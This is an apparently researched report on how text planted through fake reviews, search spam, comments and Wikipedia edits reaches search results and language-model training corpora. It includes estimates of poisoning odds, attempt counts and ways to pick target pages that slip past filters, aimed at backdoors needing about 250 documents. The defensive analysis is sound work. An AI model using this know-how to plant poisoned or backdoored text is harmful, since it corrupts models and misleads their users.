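Platforms also have mixed motives for removing fakes. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, modelled how Amazon's shoppers respond to fake reviews and to their own doubts about them. In the model, fakes eventually harm the platform. But according to the UCLA Anderson Review, quietly removing them is the worst policy for short-run revenue, because the platform loses the inflated sales and shoppers don't become more trusting. The most profitable policy in the model is to convince the public that policing is strict while blocking only enough fakes to be believed.

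That is a model's prediction, not evidence about what any company does. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, notes that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up. The Bureau has made no finding against the company.

A platform's decisions can still be useful evidence if researchers check them against something else. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) treated the roughly 16% of restaurant reviews that Yelp's software filtered out as a stand-in for fakes. A restaurant was more likely to cheat when it had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which gain less from Yelp, cheated less. Unfavourable fakes were more common for restaurants facing more competition, and presumably came from their rivals. These findings depend on the filter picking out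 fakes and not just unusual reviews. As a check, the researchers studied businesses that a Yelp sting had caught soliciting reviews, and the results supported their main findings.

The products that bought reviews on Amazon differ from the restaurants on Yelp. At the time of the first recruiting post, the median product had been on sale for five months and had 45 reviews and 4.5 stars. 14% were rated below four stars, compared with 19.5% of their competitors. An investigator who looked only for new or badly rated products would have missed most of them. Earlier campaigns may have inflated some of these ratings, and restaurants on Yelp may behave differently from sellers on Amazon.

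Direct observation can also miss sellers who buy reviews. The research assistants could watch only the groups they could find, and well-known brands, which were almost absent from the sample, may buy reviews through more private channels. But the researchers identified the buyers without relying on Amazon's judgment, so they could see which reviews Amazon had left up.

### What verification, filters and warnings achieve

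Purchase verification does little to separate real reviews from paid ones. On the products in the Amazon study, 98% of the deleted reviews came from verified purchases, compared with 96% of those that stayed up, so a developer who kept only verified reviews would keep nearly all the fakes.

Verification does make fakes more expensive, though. Without it, Rosamund could post reviews for the price of the accounts and the writing. Verification also seems to discourage attacks on competitors. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), which also used data from the Facebook groups, found that sellers bought only positive reviews. If Rosamund wanted a bad review of a rival's $25 fertiliser, it would pay the reviewer the same $27.37 and get nothing back from the sale. Many of the customers put off by the review might also choose a third brand. The unfavourable fakes on Yelp fit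 this explanation, because reviewers there don't have to prove they bought a meal.

Amazon seems fairly good at choosing which reviews to delete. The deleted reviews had higher ratings than the others (4.65 stars against 4.24), nearly twice as many photos, and text about a fifth longer. Luca and Zervas found that Yelp's filter was less likely to remove long reviews. A filter tuned to one site's fakes may therefore work badly on another's, and a training-data filter that scores detailed prose highly may favour the reviews that sellers pay for.

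Amazon's review deletions in March 2020 are the best evidence that removal can work if it is fast enough. Products that recruited reviewers around that time gained few extra reviews, and their sales continued to fall. Amazon apparently targeted reviewers rather than products, since the deletions were concentrated on particular people. One dishonest account can lead a moderator to fakes on many pages, including pages that look normal.

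Yelp has also put public warnings on the pages of businesses that it caught buying reviews. In laboratory experiments cited by He and colleagues, marking fake reviews but leaving them in place increased people's trust in the platform. Sellers may keep cheating even if shoppers trust the platform more. General education seems to achieve less, and Osborne concludes that awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews. A warning can help a model developer only if the software that extracts the page's text keeps the warning with the review.

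### Fines and lawsuits

Since 21 October 2024, a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has forbidden businesses to write, buy or sell reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), the rule also covers AI-generated reviews, undisclosed reviews by employees, and payments that depend on a review being positive or negative. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If each fake review counted as a violation, a 1 in 2,700 chance of paying the maximum would roughly double the expected cost of Rosamund's $19.37 review.

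The actual risk has probably been much lower. In late December 2025, DLA Piper (2025) knew of only one case in which the FTC had alleged a breach of the rule, though FTC staff had also sent warning letters to ten companies. KJK (2026) describes the letters as the agency's first coordinated sweep under the rule, prompted by consumer complaints and information the companies had submitted. In 2020, the Facebook groups alone carried about 13,000 requests a day, although that figure counts some sellers more than once. Many sellers are also hard for a US court to reach. He and colleagues found US trademark records for about 70% of the products, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China.

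A lawsuit filed in May 2026 suggests that an investigation does not always stop fake reviews. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) accuses a Chicago company, Premium Home Service, of inventing thousands of local repair firms and posting fake praise for them. One supposed customer gave five stars to 29 of these firms in different cities at about the same time. The complaint alleges that the company kept creating or buying fake reviews after the FTC formally demanded information in February 2024. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

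A UK ban on fake reviews took effect in April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which also lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine companies without going to court first. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports 20 investigations under the new powers and, since April 2026, fines of more than £11.8 million. But these totals cover all consumer cases, including those about airlines and car parks, so they are weak evidence about fake reviews.

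Regulators and platforms also pursue the brokers who connect businesses with reviewers. Nobody seems to have measured how many fake reviews this prevents. Facebook's groups came back quickly, which is a discouraging sign, and Osborne finds that brokers have kept up with better detection by getting better at evading it.

### Reviews written by AI

Some brokers now sell reviews written by AI. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) describes a man in Singapore who allegedly supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses. The country's consumer regulator says he used both AI and reviewers recruited on Telegram, and gave clients a dashboard for managing their ratings.

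US policy has become more lenient towards companies whose AI tools can write fake reviews. In 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating customer reviews. Mondaq reports that the Commission later decided its complaint had not met the legal requirements and the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. A business that posts fake reviews still breaks FTC rules, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

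AI probably lowers the cost of fake reviews much less on Amazon than elsewhere. Nearly all of Rosamund's $19.37 goes on the product, tax and fees, and the reviewer writes the text in return for a free bag of fertiliser. On sites that don't require proof of purchase, the main expenses are writing and accounts, and a language model makes the writing almost free. The model can also vary the wording. The 29 reviews in the Premium Home Service case praised similar qualities in slightly different words, so a check for exact copies would have missed many of them.

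The reward for faking reviews may be growing as well. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) describes Trustpilot research that found reviews matter more commercially now that people use AI to research purchases. Trustpilot has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, since a review that affects an AI assistant's answer can influence people who never visit the review site.

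### Deleted reviews in a training corpus

When Amazon deletes a fake review, the review remains in every copy of the product page that crawlers have already made. A pipeline that removes near-duplicate pages, like Olmo 3's, may occasionally discard the fake by accident, if it keeps a later version of the page without the review. If the page has changed a lot between crawls, the pipeline may keep both versions.

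A developer could deliberately return to review pages before training and drop any review that has disappeared. At Amazon's pace, a second visit after two months would catch just over half of the reviews that the site would ever delete. This takes time, also removes honest reviews that the site or their writers took down, and misses fakes that the site never finds.

Defences that raise the price of fake reviews work best against people who need to make a profit. A thousand reviews would cost Rosamund about $19,400, and it would have to sell more than 2,400 extra bags to recover the money. At $50 a review, it would need to sell 6,250 extra bags and might well give up. A government that wanted a thousand reviews making a claim about a rival country's products would have no sales target to meet, and $50,000 is a small sum for a state. Activists might pay even less, because volunteers can use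 their own accounts and review things they have already bought. Higher prices still limit how much text governments and activists can plant, but neither has a break-even point past which the campaign stops being worthwhile.

Posting on much of the web doesn't carry this cost. The comment form on the rose-pruning page doesn't require a purchase or a history of earlier comments, so Rosamund can post there for little more than the cost of writing the text.

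## How search results are manipulated and defended

A comment on a web page, such as one about pruning roses, can include a link. Spammers have planted links in comments and on message boards since the early 2000s, because search engines treat a link to a page as a sign that the page is worth reading.

### How links raise a page's rank

Thousands of pages may match a search for "rose fertiliser", so a search engine needs a way to put them in order. PageRank, the score on which Google's founders built their search engine, does this with links. A page scores high if many pages link to it, and a link is worth more if it comes from a page that has a high score and few other links. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the formula as

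r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

where r(p) is the score of page p, the sum covers every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the total number of pages, and α is a constant, usually 0.85. In other words, each page divides 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to, and every page also receives a small fixed amount, (1 − α)/N, even if nothing links to it.

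Link farms exploit the fixed amount. If Rosamund creates 1,000 new pages that link only to its shop, each page passes on 85% of the fixed amount, so together they add 850 times that amount to the shop's score, although nobody outside the company has recommended it.

### Spreading trust from hand-checked sites

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues designed at Stanford University and Yahoo, relies on the fact that good pages seldom link to spam. People first check a small seed set of sites by hand. TrustRank then divides among the good seeds alone the fixed amount of score that PageRank divides among all pages. The rest of the calculation works as in PageRank, so trust weakens by 15% with each link it crosses, and a page with hundreds of links passes on very little through each one.

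Suppose a university's botany department is the only seed, with a trust score of 1. The department links to a garden club and to the rose-pruning page. The garden club links only to the rose-pruning page, which contains four links, one of them in a comment by Rosamund's marketer.

The botany department passes on 0.85, so the garden club and the rose-pruning page get 0.425 each. The garden club passes 85% of its 0.425 to the rose-pruning page, which brings that page to 0.786. The rose-pruning page passes on 85% of its 0.786, and Rosamund's shop receives a quarter of that, or 0.167. The farm pages have no trust to pass on. The table compares these scores with PageRank, in multiples of the fixed amount.

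| Page | Pages that link to it | PageRank | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botany department (seed) | None | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| Garden club | Botany department | 1.4 | 0.425 |
| Rose-pruning page | Botany department, garden club | 2.6 | 0.786 |
| Rosamund's shop | Rose-pruning page, 1,000 farm pages | 851.6 | 0.167 |
| Each farm page | None | 1.0 | 0 |

The shop's PageRank is more than 300 times that of the rose-pruning page, but its trust is only about a fifth as high and comes entirely from a link in one comment. The owner of the site where the comment appears can cut that trust to zero by deleting the comment or by marking the link "nofollow", a label for links that search engines should not credit.

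Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. To find useful seeds, they looked for sites that led to many others through chains of links. Many of the top-ranked sites were spam, because spammers had copied an entire public directory of links to make their sites look useful. The researchers took the top 25,000 candidates, dropped those not listed in any major web directory, and checked 1,250 of the remaining 7,900 by hand. They kept 178, all run by an identifiable organisation such as a university, a company or a government agency.

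They then sorted all the sites into 20 bands by PageRank, and into bands of the same sizes by TrustRank, and examined a sample. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank band were spam, while the top five TrustRank bands contained virtually no spam.

TrustRank did much less well lower down its ranking. Judging by the paper's figures, a search engine that kept only the top ten bands would have kept 55% of the good sites in the sample and about 40% of the spam. The method is therefore good at identifying a small group of reliable sites but poor at separating good sites from spam among the rest. It also gave a score of zero to more than 13 million sites that had no incoming links. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this unimportant, since such sites rank low in search results anyway. But a developer who used TrustRank to filter a training corpus would lose these sites, which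 make up over 40% of the total and include many honest ones.

### Bought links and borrowed reputations

A spammer who can't create trust can try to buy links from trusted sites. In February 2011, the New York Times reported that someone had paid for thousands of links to the American department store J.C. Penney on unrelated websites. During the Christmas season, the store had ranked at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding". It denied authorising the links. Google's staff manually penalised the store, and within hours it fell dozens of places for some searches.

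Staff can't investigate every site, so in April 2012 Google released Penguin, a change to its ranking software that demoted sites with manipulative links. Since 2016, Penguin has mostly ignored such links instead of demoting the sites they point to. The buyer still wastes the money, but a company can no longer so easily harm a rival by buying bad links to the rival's site. iPullRank's *The Vicious Cycle of SEO* summarises a talk in which the search consultant Lily Ray placed Penguin in a repeating cycle, where marketers discover a tactic, share it widely and lose it when Google responds. (SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the business of making pages rank higher.)

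In March 2024, Google introduced policies against three more tactics, two of which depend on a reputation that somebody else has built:

- **Expired domain abuse** means buying a lapsed web address and using its reputation to promote new material. One of Google's examples is casino content on a former elementary school's site. Bought domains can also be a route into training datasets.
- **Site reputation abuse** means placing an outsider's page on a respected site so that it ranks better than it would elsewhere, such as a "best casinos" page on a medical site.
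- **Scaled content abuse** means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. As Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*, notes, the policy applies whether people or AI wrote them.

Pages on a respected site have an advantage because Google generally assumes that a page is as good as the rest of its domain. Publishers objected to the penalties for site reputation abuse because sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are an ordinary source of income for newspapers. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025. Since 30 August 2026, Google has not applied these manual penalties to results shown to users in the European Economic Area. There, it may instead rank the outsider's section separately from the rest of the site, so the section has to compete on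 its own merits.

### How long the corrections last

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, followed this contest for a year. They collected the top 20 results for 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that shows Google's results. After a first collection in August 2022, they repeated the searches about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They looked especially at affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when a reader buys something. Honest reviewers use these links too, but the commissions also give spammers a reason to mass-produce reviews.

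Many review spam sites disappeared from Google's results immediately or within two weeks after a ranking update. Sites that mass-produced superficial reviews alongside some real articles lasted longer, and often vanished only temporarily. The pages with the most affiliate links became less extreme after the updates of September 2022, February 2023 and April 2023, but this change slowly reversed between updates.

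Bevendorff and colleagues call the effect of Google's updates "mostly short-lived" but don't estimate how long each one lasted. The main updates they mark from September 2022 onward were between 7 and 22 weeks apart, so the recovery of spam they saw between updates took weeks or a few months. Google's results still contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, and Bing's most link-heavy pages had far fewer affiliate links by August 2023 than in February. But the vocabulary of the pages became more repetitive on all the search engines, which the researchers take as a sign of falling quality.

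The study covers only product reviews, which attract more spam than most subjects, and it ended before the 2024 policies. Google has continued to release spam updates since then, including four in 2026 by early October, according to *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026), so probably none of them solved the problem. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes early reports that the August update targeted mass-produced AI pages.

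The researchers also ran their searches on ChatNoir, an academic search engine that ranks pages by their words alone. About 18% of its results had affiliate links, compared with 29% for Google and 42% for Bing. ChatNoir searched an older, fixed collection of pages, which may explain some of the difference. But spammers also design their pages for Google and Bing rather than for ChatNoir. A corpus filter may have a similar advantage as long as spammers don't know how it works or don't care about passing it.

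A demoted page is still online, so a crawler can copy it even if no searcher sees it. But most of the review spam sites that Bevendorff and colleagues identified were defunct by the end of the study. A developer who revisits pages before training to find deleted reviews could therefore detect some spam sites too.

### Data voids

Rosamund would find it hard to reach the first page of results for "fertiliser", because thousands of established sites compete for it. It could easily reach the first page for a phrase that hardly anyone has written about. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses its title for searches with little relevant material, or none that is reliable. Its example is a search for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Most of the first-page results came from services that automatically generate a page for every American town. Golebiewski and boyd judged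 that anyone could get a new page into those results with a little search optimisation.

Data voids are easy to fill because a page only has to outrank the others that match the search. A manipulator with 1,000 pages might still not rank highly for "fertiliser", but a single page may be enough for the name of an invented plant disease. Getting people to search for that name is harder. Manipulators do this by mentioning it on talk radio, on other websites or in a Wikipedia article.

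News can also create a void. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas community, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town and the gunman to Antifa, a left-wing movement that had nothing to do with the attack. They got the claim onto the first page of results and into suggested searches. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search engines cut the headline short, so searchers saw only the false part.

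Voids of this kind close once reporters publish reliable accounts, so a corpus collected a year later will contain plenty of text that contradicts the rumour. An obscure subject may lack reliable coverage for years. Deleting the bad pages doesn't solve the problem because, as Golebiewski and boyd argue, new ones can easily replace them unless someone publishes something better. A model developer could likewise add reliable text on poorly covered subjects, but would have to identify them first.

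### Marketing aimed at AI answers

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain deliberately filled a data void. He spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had ever searched for the subject.

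Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers in Google Search were repeating Germain's claims, according to the account quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026). Anthropic's Claude did not repeat them. Some of the chatbots occasionally noted that the page might be a joke. When Germain added "this is not satire", they seemed to treat the page as more serious for a while.

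The test manipulated retrieval rather than training data, despite the title of Schneier's post. Developers can't collect a new page, train a model on it and release the model within a day, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching the web. The test therefore doesn't show whether the same page would change a model trained on it. The error was also easy to correct. A reader of Schneier's blog reported that by 25 February another chatbot, Grok, was describing the article as a deliberate fake and citing news coverage of the stunt, which had filled the gap in the search results.

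Companies use the same method to promote their products, publishing lists of the best products in their field with their own at the top. Some also agree to include one another, which Search Engine Journal compares to the old practice of exchanging links. These lists have raised companies' positions in ordinary search results and, through retrieval, their visibility in chatbots' answers. Marketers call such work generative engine optimisation, or GEO.

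Google has responded much as it did to earlier manipulation. Ray found in *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?* that several large brands lost much of their search visibility in January 2026, though Google hadn't announced an update aimed at them. In May, Google clarified that its existing spam policies also cover AI answers in its search engine, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

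Ray later examined Google's AI answers to 100 searches about business software. Some cited pages on which a company had ranked itself first, but 83% of those answers did not recommend the company, according to Rijo. Ray suggests in *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (2026) that Google now separates the pages it cites from the brands it recommends, so a company's list may help the rivals it mentions. This is plausible, but the test was small and doesn't show how often Google would have recommended the same companies without the lists. Ray also works with companies that Google has penalised, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

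Google's John Mueller said in an interview that the company's systems will eventually catch up with such tactics (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). A late correction still helps in search because it improves every answer from then on.

### Which defences a corpus can use

Among defenses against search manipulation, source reputation seems to have had the most lasting effect. The evidence is indirect, because Google doesn't publish how it measures trust, but spammers use paid links, expired domains and pages on respected sites to acquire a reputation they can't easily create themselves. An AI developer can measure reputation before training, and the history of search suggests some precautions. A domain that changes owners should lose its old reputation. A site's sponsored pages and comments need separate scores from its articles. Using reputation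 to decide how often a document appears in the training mix is also safer than excluding every low-scoring site, which would remove honest sites that nobody links to.

Taking away the ranking benefit works because a commercial spammer earns money from a high position, and the search engine can lower that position at any time. An AI developer can't demote a page that has already influenced a trained model's weights. Before training, the developer can include suspect text less often or leave it out, but this does little to discourage the people who plant it, because they can't see it happen. Search engines help indirectly, because when a tactic stops making money, marketers produce fewer pages of that kind for crawlers to copy. But a lower ranking doesn't deter someone who writes only for a training corpus.

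Manual penalties are fast and severe once someone has identified a site, but they depend on skilled staff and can lead to legal disputes, as they have in Europe. The equivalent for a corpus is a blocklist, which protects only models not yet trained. Other developers can't simply copy Google's decisions, because Google notifies the penalised site's owner but doesn't publish a list.

A search penalty would be an imperfect guide to what to remove from a corpus, even if it were public. J.C. Penney's own pages described real dresses and bedding, and the manipulation consisted of links on other people's sites, so removing the store's text would not have made a corpus more accurate. Owners can also clean up a site and have the penalty lifted, but the spam remains in any snapshot taken earlier. A useful blocklist would therefore record what each site did and when.

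## Estimating how much planted text reaches a training corpus

Text planted on a web page affects a language model's training only if a crawler copies the page and the developer's filters keep it. The inclusion probability is the chance that both happen. Dividing the number of poisoned documents an attacker wants in the corpus by this probability gives the number of pages the attacker has to plant text on.

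Researchers mostly skipped this step until recently. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues point out that a very large literature assumed an attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. They looked for ways an attacker could do this in practice and found two, one that depends on buying web addresses and another on timing.

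### Buying expired addresses

Some image datasets are too large or legally risky to share as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and users download the images themselves. If the image at an address changes after the maintainers list it, later users get the new one. Carlini and colleagues call deliberately changing the images this way split-view poisoning. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put new images at the listed addresses.

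The researchers checked ten datasets and found that all of them were vulnerable. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

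To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each and returned an error message whenever someone requested an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that a hostile owner could have poisoned.

The researchers also searched for real attacks by looking for images that had changed on domains with new owners. In CC-3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, one domain matched, but its owner was only showing advertisements. They found no case in LAION-400M, but this is weaker evidence because about 183 million of its images had changed since the original release and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand domains.

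After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six of the datasets began publishing hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a text corpus built from it doesn't have this weakness. Someone who buys a gardening site today can't alter last year's copy of its rose page and can only add text for later crawls.

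### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

When Carlini and colleagues did their research, the Wikimedia Foundation took a snapshot of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at nearly the same speed each time, and the Foundation published their progress. The researchers could therefore usually predict, to within about 30 minutes, when a program would reach a given article. In what they call frontrunning, an attacker edits the article just before then, which can get a false sentence into the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverts the edit.

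They combined their predictions with records of how long Wikipedia editors had taken to revert other people's edits between January 2021 and June 2022, and made no test edits of their own. About half of the reverted edits lasted more than five minutes, 32% lasted more than an hour and 10% lasted more than a day. With the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would have been in the snapshot.

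Carlini and colleagues describe this as the ability to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, though they add that blocks and rate limits on editing would probably prevent this. The figure is more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit gets into a snapshot. The average reverted edit lasted 2.5 hours. An edit of that length made at a random time has only about a 0.35% chance of being in a monthly snapshot (2.5 hours out of 720), so good timing improves its chances nearly twentyfold. A hoax article created at a random time has a 4.5% to 6.7% chance, close to that of the well-timed edit, because some hoaxes last for months.

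The 6.5% is also a deliberately conservative estimate. The researchers knew only roughly when each article had been copied, so they counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the earliest possible copying time and remained until the latest. Their records also leave out false statements that nobody reverted, which would be in every later snapshot.

Many other language editions were easier targets. Among 35 of them, the equivalent figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when each page will be copied.

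An attacker's edit also has to be in the snapshot that a developer later chooses. For example, a short-lived edit timed for the April 2023 snapshot would not have reached Olmo 3's training data, which included the March copy instead.

The Wikimedia Foundation's researchers acknowledged the problem, and its snapshots have since changed, though apparently for other reasons. According to its *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), the Foundation stopped the mid-month snapshots in January 2026 and began publishing files from a new export system. It recommends the new files because they are more stable and doesn't mention poisoning. The new files draw on a table of current article text that the Foundation updates daily, according to its *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). An attacker would presumably have to predict the timing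 of that update, so the 6.5% figure doesn't apply to the new files. But the old system still produces a widely used file of current articles, and the Foundation had no plan to retire it.

### Working out the odds for a comment

Most of a corpus comes from ordinary websites that an attacker doesn't own and whose crawl dates are hard to predict. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate how much planted text gets through in these conditions. It multiplies three probabilities:

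P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(crawler captures the text) × P(filters keep it)

Each probability applies only to pages that got through the previous step, so the estimate allows for connections between the steps. The last probability, for example, is the chance that the filters keep a page after the crawler has captured a planted comment from it. If pages with comments are spam more often than other pages, measuring this probability on comment pages takes that into account, while using the average for the whole web would not.

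For the first probability, the researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them.

They estimated the second without posting anything on real websites. In saved copies of pages, they replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the text extraction tool used for Olmo 3, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. They also set up private copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, and confirmed that a crawler could find new comments there.

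Finally, they ran the extracted pages through Olmo 3's filters, and 5.5% survived. The inclusion probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The introduction gives 0.15%, but the difference is too small to affect the paper's conclusions.

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would need about 190,000 random pages, which is 250 divided by the inclusion probability. The table shows where the attempts fail.

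| Step | Share that gets through | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker tries random pages | – | 186,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,320 |
| Extracted text includes the planted comment | 71.9% | 4,550 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,310 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 529 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 249 |

Removing duplicates made no difference in this test, but the pages came from a single crawl. Olmo 3 draws on 104 crawls, and its rule of keeping the newest of several near-identical pages would tend to preserve a newly planted comment. The rule would also tend to remove a comment that a moderator had deleted, if the crawler returned to the page afterwards.

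The filters score whole pages, so a short comment changes the score little. Ettinger and colleagues' totals imply that the average web document in the collection from which the Olmo 3 developers drew their final mix has about 840 tokens, while a 37-word comment has about 50. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant.

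They also tested whether an attacker could get more comments past the filters by improving the text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. In one example, a comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic. An attacker therefore gains more from choosing the right page than from rewriting the comment.

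### Why advertisements don't get in

Advertising looks like an even easier way to plant text. On many websites, automated auctions choose the advertisements as each page loads, so an advertiser can reach thousands of sites without asking their owners.

Graf and colleagues examined about 1.06 million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the same crawl. Of these slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl doesn't run the scripts that load advertisements. The researchers could not classify 6.9%, and 0.15% contained an image. None contained a text advertisement. If the slots are a fair sample, the true share of text advertisements is very probably below three in a million.

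Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers revisited 10,000 of the pages with one that does. Most of the ad slots then filled, but 75.9% of the ad units were frames loaded from another site. Browsers keep a frame's contents separate from the surrounding page, so the crawler couldn't read the wording. Another 5.6% put text in the page itself. The researchers inspected these by hand and found that about two-thirds were topic suggestions from Google and the rest were stray code.

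The second probability in the formula is therefore effectively zero, and so is the product, no matter how many pages carry advertisements. This is a good reason to estimate every step, since someone who counted only the pages open to outside text would have ranked advertisements as a serious threat.

The result applies only to automated advertising, because the researchers left out sponsored articles, affiliate links and banners that a site sells directly. A sponsored article is usually part of the page's own text, so a crawler can probably copy it like any other article. But Rosamund would have to pay each site's owner and get the article accepted, which would make reaching thousands of sites much harder.

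### Comparing comments with Wikipedia

To give the 0.13% figure a sense of scale, Graf and colleagues compare it with Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's data. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents from which the developers drew their final mix, or 0.067%. On this comparison, planted comments could affect about twice as many documents as the two sites supplied.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering and the removal of duplicates. The comment figure would be larger as a share of filtered documents. If an attacker posted on every page with comments, about 2.4% of crawled pages would contain planted text after extraction (3.4% × 71.9%). The rule-based and English filters kept 11.6% of pages with planted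 comments, compared with 15.4% of all documents in Olmo 3's pipeline. Planted comments could therefore appear in a little under 2% of the filtered documents, if the removal of duplicates affected all pages equally.

A real attacker is unlikely to get close to that, because it would mean posting on 3.4% of a crawl of more than two billion pages, or over 70 million pages. The comparison shows how much of the corpus strangers can post on, but it is little help in estimating how much a campaign could fill.

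For an attacker with a limited budget, the chance of success per attempt matters more. A comment on a page that accepts comments has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus (71.9% × 5.5%). A well-timed edit to English Wikipedia had at least a 6.5% chance of being in the snapshot, and the final Olmo 3 mix included about 64% of the available Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents, which also gives about 4%. By either route, an attacker would need around 6,000 attempts to place 250 documents.

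The Wikipedia edits would be much easier to notice than the comments. All 6,000 would have to appear on one closely watched site within about a day, and administrators could block the accounts and revert all their edits. An attacker could spread the comments over thousands of sites and several months, and each site's owner would see only a few.

### Which errors raise or lower the risk

The sample has more than 180,000 pages, so chance has little effect on the 3.4% figure, but exactly what the figure counts is less clear. Graf and colleagues report in an appendix 372,883 pages with comment platforms in 100 of the crawl's files. The whole crawl has 2.16 billion pages in 100,000 files (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025, *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*), so 100 files should hold about 2.16 million. That would put comment platforms on about 17% of pages, five times the share in the main estimate.

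The difference may arise because the larger number includes pages that run comment software but have no comments. Only 84,429 of the 372,883 pages, or 23%, had forms that people could use without creating an account. They make up about 3.9% of the crawl, close to the 3.4% in the main estimate. If 3.4% is in effect the share of pages with open forms, the estimate needs no correction. If only 23% of the pages in that 3.4% have open forms, someone without accounts would need about 820,000 attempts instead of 186,000.

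Spam controls are a larger source of uncertainty. A site may hold comments for approval, reject suspicious text or block an address that posts too often, and a saved copy of the page may not show these controls. Moderators may also delete a comment before a crawler arrives. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that hidden controls could make their estimate too high, but they could not measure the effect without posting on real sites.

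Failures are also likely to come in groups. In the appendix's count, 85% of the pages run on WordPress. If many of those sites share a spam filter, the filter may reject a campaign on all of them. An attacker who expects 250 successes could then end up with almost none, or with far more than 250 if the campaign gets past the filter.

The crawler has to visit the page after the attacker posts the comment, and the formula doesn't account for this. Vaughan and Nagel report that 783 million pages in the December crawl, or 36%, were at addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before. The other 64% were repeat visits. In June 2026 the share of repeat visits was about 77%, based on the counts in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). These figures don't show what fraction of previously visited pages the crawler returns to, or how soon.

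An attacker who chooses pages carefully needs fewer attempts. The estimate assumes that the attacker picks pages at random, and 96.6% of those have no comments. Trying only pages with comments cuts the number of attempts by a factor of about 29, to 6,300. Also limiting the choice to English pages cuts it to about 2,600. An attacker could also run candidate pages through Olmo 3's published filters before posting on them.

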